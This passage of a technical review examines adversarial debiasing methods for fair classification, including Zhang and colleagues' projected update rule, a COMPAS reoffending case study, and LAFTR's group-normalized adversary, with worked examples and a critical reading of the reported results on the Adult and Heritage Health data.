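The other main result is that adversarial training reduced all the gaps much more when S had equal numbers of men and women than when it had the natural proportions. Results also varied less between runs, but accuracy fell further. Group proportions do not change what a perfect adversary enforces, so the difference must arise during training. One likely cause is that fooling the adversary improves the encoder's objective less when the groups are unbalanced, so the same λ has a weaker effect. About 85% of high earners in Adult are men, so an adversary that always outputs 0.85 for "man" has an average log-loss of only 0.42, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess on a balanced sample. A batch of 32 high earners also contains only about five women, which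 makes the gradient noisy. Zhao, Coston and colleagues correct for the imbalance in the loss instead of the sample, giving the adversary's error rate on each group equal weight.

Beutel and colleagues also varied the size of S from 500 to 4,000 people. In most cases 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to significantly affect the fairness gaps. At that size the adversary processes each person about 6,400 times, while the predictor processes each person in the full data about 100 times. An adversary trained repeatedly on so few examples may memorize individuals, so its loss on S is a poor guide to how much information Z contains about other people. The 8,140 people in the test set give a better check.

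An owner must also collect more than 500 attribute labels to get 500 balanced examples, because picking equal numbers of men and women requires knowing each person's sex first. Beutel and colleagues' counts for Adult imply that women make up 39% of low earners, so finding 250 of them at random takes about 640 labels. Finding 250 women among the high earners takes about 1,700. If the smaller group were 5% of the population, finding 250 of its members would take about 5,000.

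### When the owner needs the attribute

The owner needs A for the people in S during training, and for a set of test cases to measure the gaps. Nobody needs A when the model is in use, because the owner discards the adversary and the encoder uses only X. This partly motivated Beutel and colleagues, who had in mind recommender systems that lack data on a user's race or age. Hardt and colleagues' post-training adjustment needs A for every new applicant, as does an adversarially trained model that takes A as an input, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

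Even the training labels can be hard to get. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the obstacles. The EU's data protection regulation restricts collecting data on racial or ethnic origin, American creditors must be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex, and people often decline to share this information.

The people in S do not need a recorded Y either. In *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained the adversary on data that could overlap with the main training data or be entirely separate. On 100,000 tweets, attribute labels for 10% of the tweets gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and true positive rate gap as labels for all of them. With 1%, the gap still fell, but with a greater loss of accuracy. Using race labels from a different set of tweets worked less well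 than having labels for 1% of the original tweets, but better than replacing predictions at random. Without recorded outcomes, the owner cannot restrict S to people with Y = 1, and so cannot choose equal opportunity.

### Missing, inferred and wrong labels

When attribute labels are missing, another option is to predict them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes FairGNN, a method for data about people linked in a network, which trains one model to estimate the missing labels and an adversary to predict both the known and the estimated ones. According to Wang and colleagues, it is unsuitable when too many labels are missing. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples, clusters people and assigns each cluster the most common group among its labelled members. With labels for as little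 as 5% of the data, the result was still less biased than ordinary compression, although accuracy and fairness both declined as labels became scarcer. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning medical image assistants, predicts sex from radiology images with scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 on two datasets, so the images reveal the attribute that the representation should hide.

Predicted labels are sometimes wrong, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose S has equal numbers from each group and a random fraction p of the attribute labels is flipped. Any classifier's test discrepancy, measured with these labels, is (1 − 2p) times the true one. With 30% of the labels flipped, a true discrepancy of 0.20 is measured as 0.08. A true discrepancy of zero is still measured as zero, so random mistakes leave the target unchanged but weaken the pressure on the encoder.

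*FairSplit* (2026) reports results for a different fairness method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The parity gap was 52.8 percentage points without a fairness method. With the method, it was 21.8 points when 10% of the attribute labels were missing, 28.0 when 30% were missing, and 46.5 when 70% were missing. Flipping 10% of the labels gave a gap of 28.3 points, and flipping 30% eliminated the benefit. Under this method, leaving a doubtful label blank does less harm than guessing it at random.

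When errors in inferred group labels follow a pattern, equalizing outcomes across the inferred groups may not equalize them across the true groups. Suppose a bank infers applicants' sex from their other data and is right for 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women. It approves 40 of the 100 people it classifies as men, all of whom are men, and 40 of the 100 it classifies as women, 20 of whom are men. The approval rates for the inferred groups are equal, but the bank has approved 60% of the men and 20% of the women. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives formal counterexamples of this kind, in which predictions are independent of the most likely group given X but not of the true group.

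Some methods use no attribute labels. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) adds classifiers inside a text model that try to predict, without knowing the task, whether the model will get an example right. It selects the examples that a classifier is confident the model will get right, which it treats as probably containing a shortcut, and the examples that the model gets wrong. An adversary then learns to separate the selected examples from the others, and the encoder learns to prevent this. On tweets, the paper reports a 10.6% reduction in the true positive rate gap with a 0.5% loss of accuracy. But this adversary never predicts A, so its failure doesn't imply parity or equalized odds for any particular group.

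An owner without attribute labels cannot measure the gaps directly either. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It combines separate datasets that each hold some of the variables and computes the gap under every joint distribution consistent with them, which gives a range of possible gaps instead of a single figure.

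## Placing the adversary on the prediction

Beutel and colleagues gave the adversary the hidden representation, Z, while Zhang and colleagues gave it only the model's final output, Ŷ. Zhang and colleagues' approach suits a bank that makes a single decision and shares nothing else, because only the decision has to be independent of the applicant's sex.

In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) had already used this arrangement in particle physics. They wanted a classifier whose score did not depend on experimental conditions that physicists know only approximately, so they trained an adversary to predict those conditions from the score. They described the goal as equivalent to fairness with respect to a continuous attribute.

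### What the adversary receives

For demographic parity, the adversary receives Ŷ and predicts A. For equalized odds, it receives both Ŷ and the true label Y. Since the adversary can learn how A relates to Y, Ŷ helps it only if Ŷ carries information about A that Y does not. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with Y = 1, as Beutel and colleagues did.

Ŷ is the predicted probability, not the yes-or-no decision, because a hard decision gives the predictor no useful gradient. This also makes the requirement stronger, since if the probability is independent of A, the bank can move its cut-off later without opening a parity gap. The method needs no hidden layer, so it works on logistic regression. A can also be a continuous variable such as age.

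### The update rule

Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The adversary follows ordinary gradient descent on its own loss. The predictor moves its weights against

g − proj_h g − αh,

where α is a weight that the developer chooses and proj_h g is the part of g that lies along h, or (g·h / h·h) h. If h is zero, the projection is zero too.

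The first term lowers the prediction loss. The last raises the adversary's loss, as gradient reversal does. The middle term removes the part of the first that would change the adversary's loss. Suppose g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0), α = 1 and the step size is 0.1. Without the projection, the predictor moves against (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4), which is a step of (−0.2, −0.4). The dot product of this step with h gives the approximate change in the adversary's loss, −0.2, so the adversary's loss falls when it should rise. The projection of g on h is (3, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 4) and a step of (0.1, −0.4). The adversary's loss now rises by about 0.1, and the prediction loss still falls, but by about 1.3 instead of 2.2.

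The projected update equals the plain one with α raised by g·h / h·h, which is 3 in this example. A developer could set α to 4 by hand, but the value needed changes at every step. The projection removes the part of g along h even when that part would increase the adversary's loss, so it is sometimes less aggressive than the plain update.

The larger difference is where training can stop. The plain update can stop wherever g = αh, even if the adversary still has an advantage. The projected update keeps only the part of g at right angles to h, so the two cannot cancel, and training cannot stop while h is nonzero. In principle, α therefore affects how quickly the model becomes fair but not how fair it becomes. Consistent with this, Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, found that changing how fast α declined during training made little difference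 to accuracy or fairness.

They also ran their own model with and without the projection on Adult, and on copies of Adult in which they altered the income labels to strengthen the correlation with sex. They divided the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, and the projected update scored higher on every dataset. Because their adversary included an extra penalty on differences between the groups' average scores, this is evidence about the update rule more than about Zhang and colleagues' full method. On the three datasets with the strongest correlations, a public implementation of that method predicted "no" for everybody, which satisfies parity perfectly but makes the model useless.

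The guarantee that a step never helps the adversary holds only for small steps in the direction of the update. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the guarantee may not have held exactly for their steps.

### What the propositions assume

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first is that if both networks converge, the adversary ends up with the loss it would have had by ignoring Ŷ. Otherwise, the predictor could still raise that loss by moving towards a constant output, and would not have converged. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and concave in the predictor's weights (dome-shaped). It also assumes that some setting of the predictor gives everybody the same output, and that some setting of the adversary ignores Ŷ and is the best response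 to that output.

The other two propositions connect this outcome to fairness. Suppose A is discrete and the adversary is optimal, meaning it reaches the lowest log-loss possible from its inputs. With Ŷ as its only input, that loss is H(A | Ŷ), the uncertainty about A once Ŷ is known. If it equals H(A), the uncertainty without any information, then Ŷ is independent of A and demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its loss must be no lower than H(A | Y).

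In the loan example, with 100 applicants in each group, an adversary that knows nothing has a loss of 0.693. Knowing who repaid lowers it to 0.669, because 40 of the 60 repayers belong to the first group. A model satisfies equalized odds if adding its scores cannot bring the loss below 0.669. (The paper's verbal definition of equalized odds conditions on Ŷ by mistake, but its formula correctly conditions on Y.)

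Zhang and colleagues admit that most uses of neural networks do not meet the convexity and concavity assumptions. Convergence is also hard to guarantee. A weaker adversary gives a weaker result. If the adversary is a linear regression, for example, its failure to predict A shows only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with A once Y is known.

Louppe and colleagues proved that, in their own method, if the game reaches its lowest conceivable value, the classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of the attribute. When no such classifier exists, the developer has to choose a trade-off between accuracy and independence. This happens in the loan example under demographic parity, because the base rates differ.

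### A cancelled proxy and a word puzzle

In Zhang and colleagues' coin-flip simulation, the adversarially trained model cancels the proxy by subtracting the group from the noisy measurement. Given the simulation's distributions and a cut-off of 0.5, the ordinary model gives a favourable prediction to 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1. The adversarial model, which also learned a constant of 0.6, gives a favourable prediction to 76% of each group. Only 50% of group 0 has the label 1, so at least 26% of that group wrongly receives a favourable prediction.

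The second demonstration uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. A program can solve "man is to woman as he is to ?" by adding the numbers for "woman" and "he", subtracting those for "man" and finding the nearest word. Embeddings learned from ordinary text also reproduce stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues used ten pairs of male and female words to compute a gender direction, the main direction along which the paired words differ. The protected attribute was the correct answer's position along that direction, a continuous quantity.

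The predictor could change the usual answer only by subtracting some of its component along a learned vector w, and the adversary was linear. Without the adversary, w was nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, with a dot product of 0.08. With it, the dot product was 0.55, and w had a length of 0.96. The predictor still completed "man is to woman as he is to ?" with "she". For "he is to she as doctor is to ?", the closest answers were nurse, nanny and fiancée without the adversary, and nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician with it.

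This is modest evidence. A dot product of 0.55 means that w is still about 55 degrees away from the gender direction. If that direction has length 1, a vector along it would keep 70% of its length in that direction after the correction. The case for less bias also rests on example analogies, which are unreliable. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that standard analogy programs never return a word from the question. When they lifted this rule on a different set of embeddings, two common formulas answered the doctor question with "doctor". Neither of Zhang and colleagues' lists of answers includes "doctor", which suggests that their program had the same rule.

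Removing a gender direction can also leave gender recoverable from the rest of the embedding. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 99.9% of the time before the gender direction was deleted and 92.5% of the time after. Gonen and Goldberg expected Zhang and colleagues' approach to have the same problem but did not test it.

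Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested a version of it on embeddings of the 1,312 words that appear more than once in Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. The match was 99.4% at first, 88.9% after deleting the gender direction and 66% after adversarial training, where 50% would be chance. So the adversary removed more than Gonen and Goldberg expected, but not everything. However, Kenna's adversary took the embedding as input, not a model's output, and the study did not measure whether the embeddings were still useful, which matters because scrambled embeddings would also score about 50%.

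### Equalized odds on Adult

For Adult, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression as the predictor and aimed for equalized odds between men and women. Their adversary first multiplies the log-odds of the predictor's score by a learned factor of at least 1, so with a factor of 10 a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.98. This lets the adversary approximate the yes-or-no decision while still passing a gradient back to the predictor.

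At first, training often produced models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The adversary's formula may partly explain this. It combines s, s × Y and s × (1 − Y), where s is the sharpened score, and adds a constant, but it has no term for Y alone. When s is near 0, it must therefore estimate the same chance of being male for high and low earners, although 85% of high earners in the test data are men and only 61% of low earners are. The adversary then uses s to make up for the missing term. This pushes the predictor to lower the scores of high-earning men and raise those of high-earning women even where equalized odds already holds, which moves it towards parity. Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by increasing α during training.

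The final results on the 16,281 people in the test set are below. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| | Women, no adversary | Women, adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
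| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The difference in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the difference in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1.

The parity gap fell only from 17.2 points to 10.0, which equalized odds permits when base rates differ. In the test set, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners, and the adversarial model's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by about 0.49. Multiplying 0.49 by the difference in base rates gives 9.4 points, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the difference in recorded income. If the records reflect discrimination in pay, the model reproduces it.

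The true positive rates converged because the model became worse at recognizing high-earning men. Men lost 386 favourable predictions, 222 of which had been correct. Women gained 195, but 193 of those were wrong, so the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women. Women also accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors. High-earning women therefore gained almost nothing, although a lender could reasonably call the result fairer because the two groups now face similar error rates.

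Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining difference is statistically significant. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the test set has only 590 high-earning women, and the 95% interval for the difference in false negative rates is roughly −3 to +5 points. The test also ignores variation between training runs, which can be large. When *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reran adversarial debiasing on Adult, the gap in error rates averaged 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 8.6.

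The fairness toolkit Fairlearn includes Zhang and colleagues' method, and its documentation shows that the results depend heavily on tuning. In Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a first run on Adult, aimed at demographic parity, left a parity gap of 49 points, almost three times the gap of Zhang and colleagues' model without an adversary. A second run with more careful settings left a gap of 12.7 points and was 80% accurate, compared with about 76% for predicting a low income for everybody.

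### Predicting reoffending

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied an output-level adversary to criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and courts in several American states have used it. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Wadsworth and colleagues used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, training on 8,230 people and testing on 2,213, all of them Black or white.

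Their adversary was trained to predict race from the logit, the predictor's output before conversion into a probability. They used no projection term and subtracted the adversary's loss, with a weight of 1, from the predictor's loss.

| | COMPAS | Network, no adversary | Network, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share rated high risk | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
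| Gap in false positive rates | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Adding the adversary lowered it by 0.02 and did not reduce accuracy, which is a good result for a model with such small gaps. This result also shows that the projection isn't always necessary.

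The adversary never received the true outcome, so training encouraged only parity, yet the error rates also became nearly equal. Parity and equalized odds conflict less when a model predicts poorly. With an accuracy of 0.70, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by only about 0.4, so if base rates differ by ten points, equalized odds requires a parity gap of about four points.

The model was slightly worse calibrated than COMPAS, where calibration means that people of different races with the same score reoffend equally often. The labels are a more serious problem. Wadsworth and colleagues argue for equal high-risk rates partly because Black people are more likely than white people to be jailed for the same conduct. If so, the recorded outcomes are biased too, and the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, which depend on those outcomes, are less informative than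 the gap in high-risk ratings.

They also tried giving the adversary a hidden layer instead of the logit. That version was less stable and needed more tuning, so they kept the logit.

### A fair output from a revealing representation

An output-level adversary constrains only one set of predictions. Suppose the last hidden layer of the bank's model contains two numbers, a repayment score that is independent of sex, and a 1 for women or a 0 for men. If the output layer gives the second number a weight of zero, the adversary fails to predict sex and the bank's decisions satisfy parity. But an insurer that receives the hidden layer from the bank can read each applicant's sex from it. Zhang and colleagues' simulation is similar, because the model receives the group as an input and cancels it only in the final sum.

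A language-model experiment shows that this can happen in practice. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between each occupation's gap in true positive rates and its share of women. Training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. When they then retrained only the last layer on the original data, as a new user might, the correlation rose to 0.70.

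In another run, Orgad and colleagues never updated the language model. Balancing the data still brought the correlation down to 0.15, so the last layer alone had produced the improvement. They did not use an adversary, but an adversary on the output also leaves the predictor free to make its whole correction in the last layer.

This may not matter for a bank with one decision to make. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared text classifiers that hide the attribute from the representation, others that adjust only the predictions, and one that explicitly uses the attribute. They found no correlation between how much the representations revealed about the attribute and how equal the true positive rates were across groups.

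The adversary's placement matters when the model's hidden layers will serve other purposes. In *FairITR* (2026), a method for learning rules that assign people to treatments, the adversary reads the hidden layer instead of the output. The paper proves that, at the optimum, the treatment decisions are independent of the protected attribute for any output layer placed on top. An adversary that reads only the prediction Ŷ can guarantee this only for the output layer it trained against.

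## Placing the adversary on the representation for others to use

An owner that passes its hidden layer to other companies needs an adversary trained on the hidden layer. Madras and colleagues designed LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations) for this situation. The predictor stands in for a user who wants accuracy and is indifferent to fairness, and the adversary for a user who wants to discriminate. After training, the owner discards both, keeps the encoder, and gives its output Z to the users.

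LAFTR has the same four networks as ALFR, and its loss is

L = α × (prediction error) + β × (reconstruction error) + γ × (adversary's score).

β and γ weight different terms than in ALFR, where β weighted the adversary and γ the predictor. The decoder receives A alongside Z, so it can restore details that depend on a person's group without needing Z to encode the group. Training alternates as in ALFR, and the main novelty is the score.

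### A score that gives each group equal weight

Edwards and Storkey's adversary maximizes a log-likelihood averaged over everybody, so the larger group dominates it. Madras and colleagues use the absolute error instead, which is the distance between Adv(Z), the adversary's probability for A = 1, and the true value of A. They average this error within each group before adding the groups together, and call the result the group-normalized ℓ1 loss. If e₀ and e₁ are the average errors on the two groups, the adversary for demographic parity maximizes

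score = 1 − e₀ − e₁.

A perfect adversary scores 1. An adversary that gives everybody the same probability p has errors of p and 1 − p, so it scores 0 whatever the sizes of the groups. When the adversary makes yes-or-no guesses, e₀ and e₁ are its error rates, and its score, when positive, equals its test discrepancy.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the loss has one average for each combination of group and label:

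score = 2 − e₀₀ − e₀₁ − e₁₀ − e₁₁,

where the first digit is the group and the second is the label. Equal opportunity needs only the two averages for the favourable label, so its score is 1 − e₀₁ − e₁₁. (The paper treats Y = 0 as the favourable outcome and uses those terms instead. The slides for the conference talk, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (2018), use Y = 1.)

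The perfect encoder from the loan example, which outputs 1 for repayers and 0 for everyone else, shows how the first two scores differ. The best parity adversary guesses "second group" whenever the digit is 0. It is wrong about 60 of the 100 people in the first group and 20 of the 100 in the second, so it scores 1 − 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.20, and training pushes the encoder to change. The adversary for equalized odds also receives the repayment label, so the digit adds no information. For each label, its error rates on the two groups add up to 1, so its score is 0 and the encoder stays as it is.

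### How one score limits every user's gap

Any yes-or-no classifier g that a user might build on Z can be turned into an adversary that guesses the opposite of g, answering "second group" (A = 1) for everyone g refuses. Suppose g approves 30% of the first group and 18% of the second, a parity gap of 0.12. The adversary is wrong about the 70% of the first group that g refuses and the 18% of the second group that g approves, so its score is 1 − 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.12, the same as the parity gap.

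The same steps work for any approval rates. If g approves a share a₀ of the first group and a smaller share a₁ of the second, the opposite adversary has errors of 1 − a₀ and a₁, and its score is

1 − (1 − a₀) − a₁ = a₀ − a₁.

If g favors the second group instead, the adversary copies g, and its score is a₁ − a₀. Every classifier on Z therefore has a matching adversary whose score equals the classifier's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high as each of these, so

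parity gap of g ≤ score of the best adversary, for every g.

The limit is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is half the H-divergence when H contains every classifier. No smaller limit would work, because a user can adopt the best adversary as a decision rule and reach the limit.

The proof treats the adversary as a yes-or-no function, but gradient training needs outputs between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues interpret an output of 0.7 as a 70% chance of guessing "group 1", and the bound then holds for the expected score. These softer outputs cannot raise the adversary's maximum score. If p₀(z) and p₁(z) are the shares of each group with representation z, then z contributes Adv(z) × (p₁(z) − p₀(z)) to the score, so the best output is 1 where z is more common in group 1 and 0 where it is less common.

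For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues measure the gap as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, so it can be as large as 2. The adversary needs Y because the group that receives more positive predictions can differ between labels. Suppose a bank approves 10% of the defaulters in the first group and 5% in the second, and refuses 35% of the repayers in the first group and 25% in the second. Among defaulters, the adversary guesses the first group for anyone approved and the second for anyone refused, which gains 0.05. Among repayers, it does the reverse and gains 0.10. Its total score of 0.15 equals the equalized odds gap. Since the adversary can choose its rule separately for each label, it can match the gap of any classifier, so the best adversary's score is again an upper limit on that gap.

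### Cross-entropy and unequal groups

Edwards and Storkey used log-loss (cross-entropy), which does not measure the test discrepancy directly. Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single-digit representation. The table gives the share of the population in each cell.

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Group 1 is 5% of the population. An adversary that minimizes cross-entropy outputs the true share of group 1 at each value of Z, which is 0.03 / 0.95 ≈ 0.03 when Z = 0 and 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 when Z = 1. Both are below 0.5, so if a cut-off at 0.5 turns these probabilities into guesses, the adversary guesses "group 0" for everybody and its test discrepancy is 0.

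The adversary that maximizes the group-normalized score guesses "group 1" when Z = 1. It correctly classifies 0.92 / 0.95 = 97% of group 0 and 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% of group 1, so its score is 0.97 + 0.40 − 1 ≈ 0.37. A lender could do real harm by approving only people with Z = 1, since it would approve 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

Cross-entropy still gives the encoder a reason to change Z in this example, because ALFR never applies the cut-off during training. The encoder responds to the adversary's probabilities, which differ between the two values of Z. The adversary's best log-loss is 0.199 without Z and 0.167 with it. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* proves that against the best log-loss adversary, the encoder minimizes the mutual information between Z and A, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. But the penalty is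 too small here, since Z removes only 16% of the uncertainty about A while allowing a parity gap of 0.37.

Weighting the groups equally would fix the example even with log-loss. The adversary's best outputs would then be 0.38 when Z = 0 and 0.93 when Z = 1, so with the cut-off at 0.5 it would make the same guesses as the group-normalized adversary and find the same discrepancy. This holds in general, because the equally weighted probability exceeds 0.5 exactly where z is more common in group 1. The example therefore supports balancing the groups, as Beutel and colleagues did by sampling and Zhao and colleagues did in the loss, but it does not favor absolute error over log-loss.

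Absolute error is also harder to train with, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the adversary uses the logistic function and gives a person in group 1 only a 0.01 probability of being in that group. The gradient with respect to the function's input has a size of 0.99 for log-loss but only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for absolute error, so an adversary trained with absolute error barely learns when it is confidently wrong. Madras and colleagues present their loss as one suitable choice and leave open whether others work better.

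### An adversary that sees only decisions

The adversaries in the two proofs use only the classifier's decision and, for equalized odds, the label. Neither needs Z. An adversary whose only input is a yes-or-no decision has four possible rules: it can always guess group 0, always guess group 1, copy the decision or reverse it. The first two score 0. The other two score plus and minus the parity gap, so the best score is the gap itself. Training against this adversary, if it is always at its best, amounts to minimizing

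prediction error + γ × parity gap.

If the adversary also receives Y, the penalty becomes the equalized odds gap. Developers can add either penalty directly, without a second network, and Madras and colleagues point to earlier methods that do something similar. The equivalence holds only for yes-or-no decisions, not for the predicted probability that Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives.

An adversary that reads Z can use many more rules than one that sees only decisions. In the earlier example, where a hidden layer holds a fair repayment score and a digit for sex, an adversary scores 0 from the decisions and 1 from the layer. The second score is the one that matters to an owner who shares the layer.

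### What the theorems leave open

Like ALFR's bound, both bounds assume the best adversary. In LAFTR's experiments, the adversary had a single hidden layer of 8 units for Adult and 20 for the health data, and it took one training step for each step of the encoder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, that LAFTR models that met a parity limit on validation data often exceeded it on test data. The users in LAFTR's experiments were also weak. Their networks had one hidden layer half as wide as the representation (4 units for Adult and 10 for the health data), so the experiments show little about users with larger models than the owner's.

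The equalized odds bound covers only the label the adversary received, so it gives no guarantee to the savings bank in the earlier example. Lechner and colleagues observe that methods for equalized odds all need labels for the task in question, which conflicts with the aim of building one representation for many users.

In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023), one of LAFTR's developers, accepts that fair representations can fail when the population changes, but argues that the counterexamples can be extreme. For example, the group that used to receive most of the favourable labels might receive the fewest after release. Creager recommends working out which changes are likely before releasing a representation, and perhaps testing how easily an attacker could manipulate it. This is reasonable for a bank that knows its branches, but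 an owner who does not know who will use the representation has little basis for predicting those changes.

### The trade-off on Adult

Unlike Edwards and Storkey, Madras and colleagues tested the finished representation in a way that is close to how an outside company would use it:

1. Train the encoder on X, A and Y.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the other networks.
3. Train a new classifier on Z, with no fairness term, on people the encoder has not seen.
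4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy and fairness on test data.

On Adult, Madras and colleagues left out reconstruction and varied γ from 0.1 to 4. They compared the parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity scores with one another and with an ordinary network, and compared the parity score with a cross-entropy adversary. When the fairness gap was small, the score designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the highest accuracy at a given gap on that criterion, and the parity score tended to beat cross-entropy. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

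The advantage is small. In the slides, the accuracy axis for the equalized odds comparison runs only from 0.838 to 0.850. According to the appendix, the seven repetitions behind each point retrained only the new classifier, with different random seeds. They do not show how much the result would change if the encoder and adversary were retrained, which is where Madras and colleagues locate the instability. The curves also include only the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, which makes every method look steadier than it is. This evidence for matching the score to the criterion is therefore suggestive, and the proofs provide a stronger argument.

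The Adult test also can't show whether a representation is useful to anyone else, because the new classifier predicts the same label as the old one. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that an owner could replace Z with a single digit, the fair prediction, without changing the accuracy or fairness in such a test, but the digit would be nearly useless to a company that wanted to predict something else.

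An owner who does not know what users will want to predict has to train without their labels, which lowers accuracy somewhat. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* trained an encoder on Adult without using income, and limited how far the representation could move from the original data. At a parity gap of 0.06, a classifier trained on its representation was about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained on LAFTR's. But it reached a parity gap of almost zero with at least 79% accuracy, compared with about 75% for predicting a low income for everybody. The two methods differ in more than whether they use the label, so the 2.5 points are only a rough estimate of how much the label helps.

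### Ten new tasks on health records

Madras and colleagues tested reuse on the Heritage Health data, which contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The original label, Y, was whether a patient's Charlson index was above zero. The index estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years from their other illnesses. Each new task was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions that year. They used the ten most common of the 46 groups, whose base rates ranged from 9% to 60%.

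They trained the encoder against the equalized odds score, with γ = 1 and β = 1. Reconstruction was necessary because without it the adversary would remove everything unrelated to the original label. Setting α to 0, which removed the predictor, worked better, though the Charlson label still entered training through the adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier for each of the ten tasks on part of the roughly 20,000-patient test set.

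They compared LAFTR with four alternatives. One was an ordinary network trained directly on the records for each new task. The other three were frozen encoders trained to predict the Charlson label: one without a fairness term, one with a penalty for unequal predictions, and one with an adversary that saw only the prediction and the label. The mean gaps below are calculated from the paper's results for each task. The last column gives the accuracy of a new network trained to predict the age group from each representation.

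| Model | Mean equalized odds gap | Tasks on which it was fairest | Accuracy in predicting age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the records | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Encoder, no fairness term | 0.244 | 1 | 0.787 |
| Encoder, penalty on predictions | 0.232 | 1 | 0.784 |
| Encoder, adversary on predictions | 0.249 | 1 | 0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 | 0.761 |

LAFTR reduced the mean gap by 39% compared with the network trained on the records, and the average of the ten separate reductions is 41%. Neither calculation supports the average improvement of about 20% that the paper's text gives and Creager's thesis repeats. According to the paper, LAFTR was only marginally less accurate than the other models.

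The three other encoders had almost the same mean gap as the network trained on the records. Two of them had learned to make fair predictions of the Charlson label, but this fairness did not carry over to new tasks. This is the best evidence in the paper for letting the adversary read Z. The comparison is not clean, though, because the other encoders were trained with a predictor and LAFTR was not. The fairness terms also all had a weight of 1, but equal weights do not guarantee equal pressure.

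The improvement varied widely between tasks. For the respiratory claims coded RESPR4, the gap fell from 0.181 to 0.051. For METAB3, it fell only from 0.510 to 0.439. If the false positive and false negative rates contributed equally to the remaining gap, each would still differ by about 22 percentage points between the age groups. The paper gives one number for each task and no measure of spread, so the smallest differences in fairness, such as LAFTR's lead of 0.001 on TRAUMA and a competitor's lead of 0.003 on METAB3, mean little.

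The equalized odds theorem does not cover any of these ten results, because the adversary received the Charlson label and the users predicted something else. Hiding age among patients with the same Charlson label happened to help on tasks where models would otherwise tend to use age as a shortcut. It is uncertain how far this generalizes, and later tests are a reason for caution.

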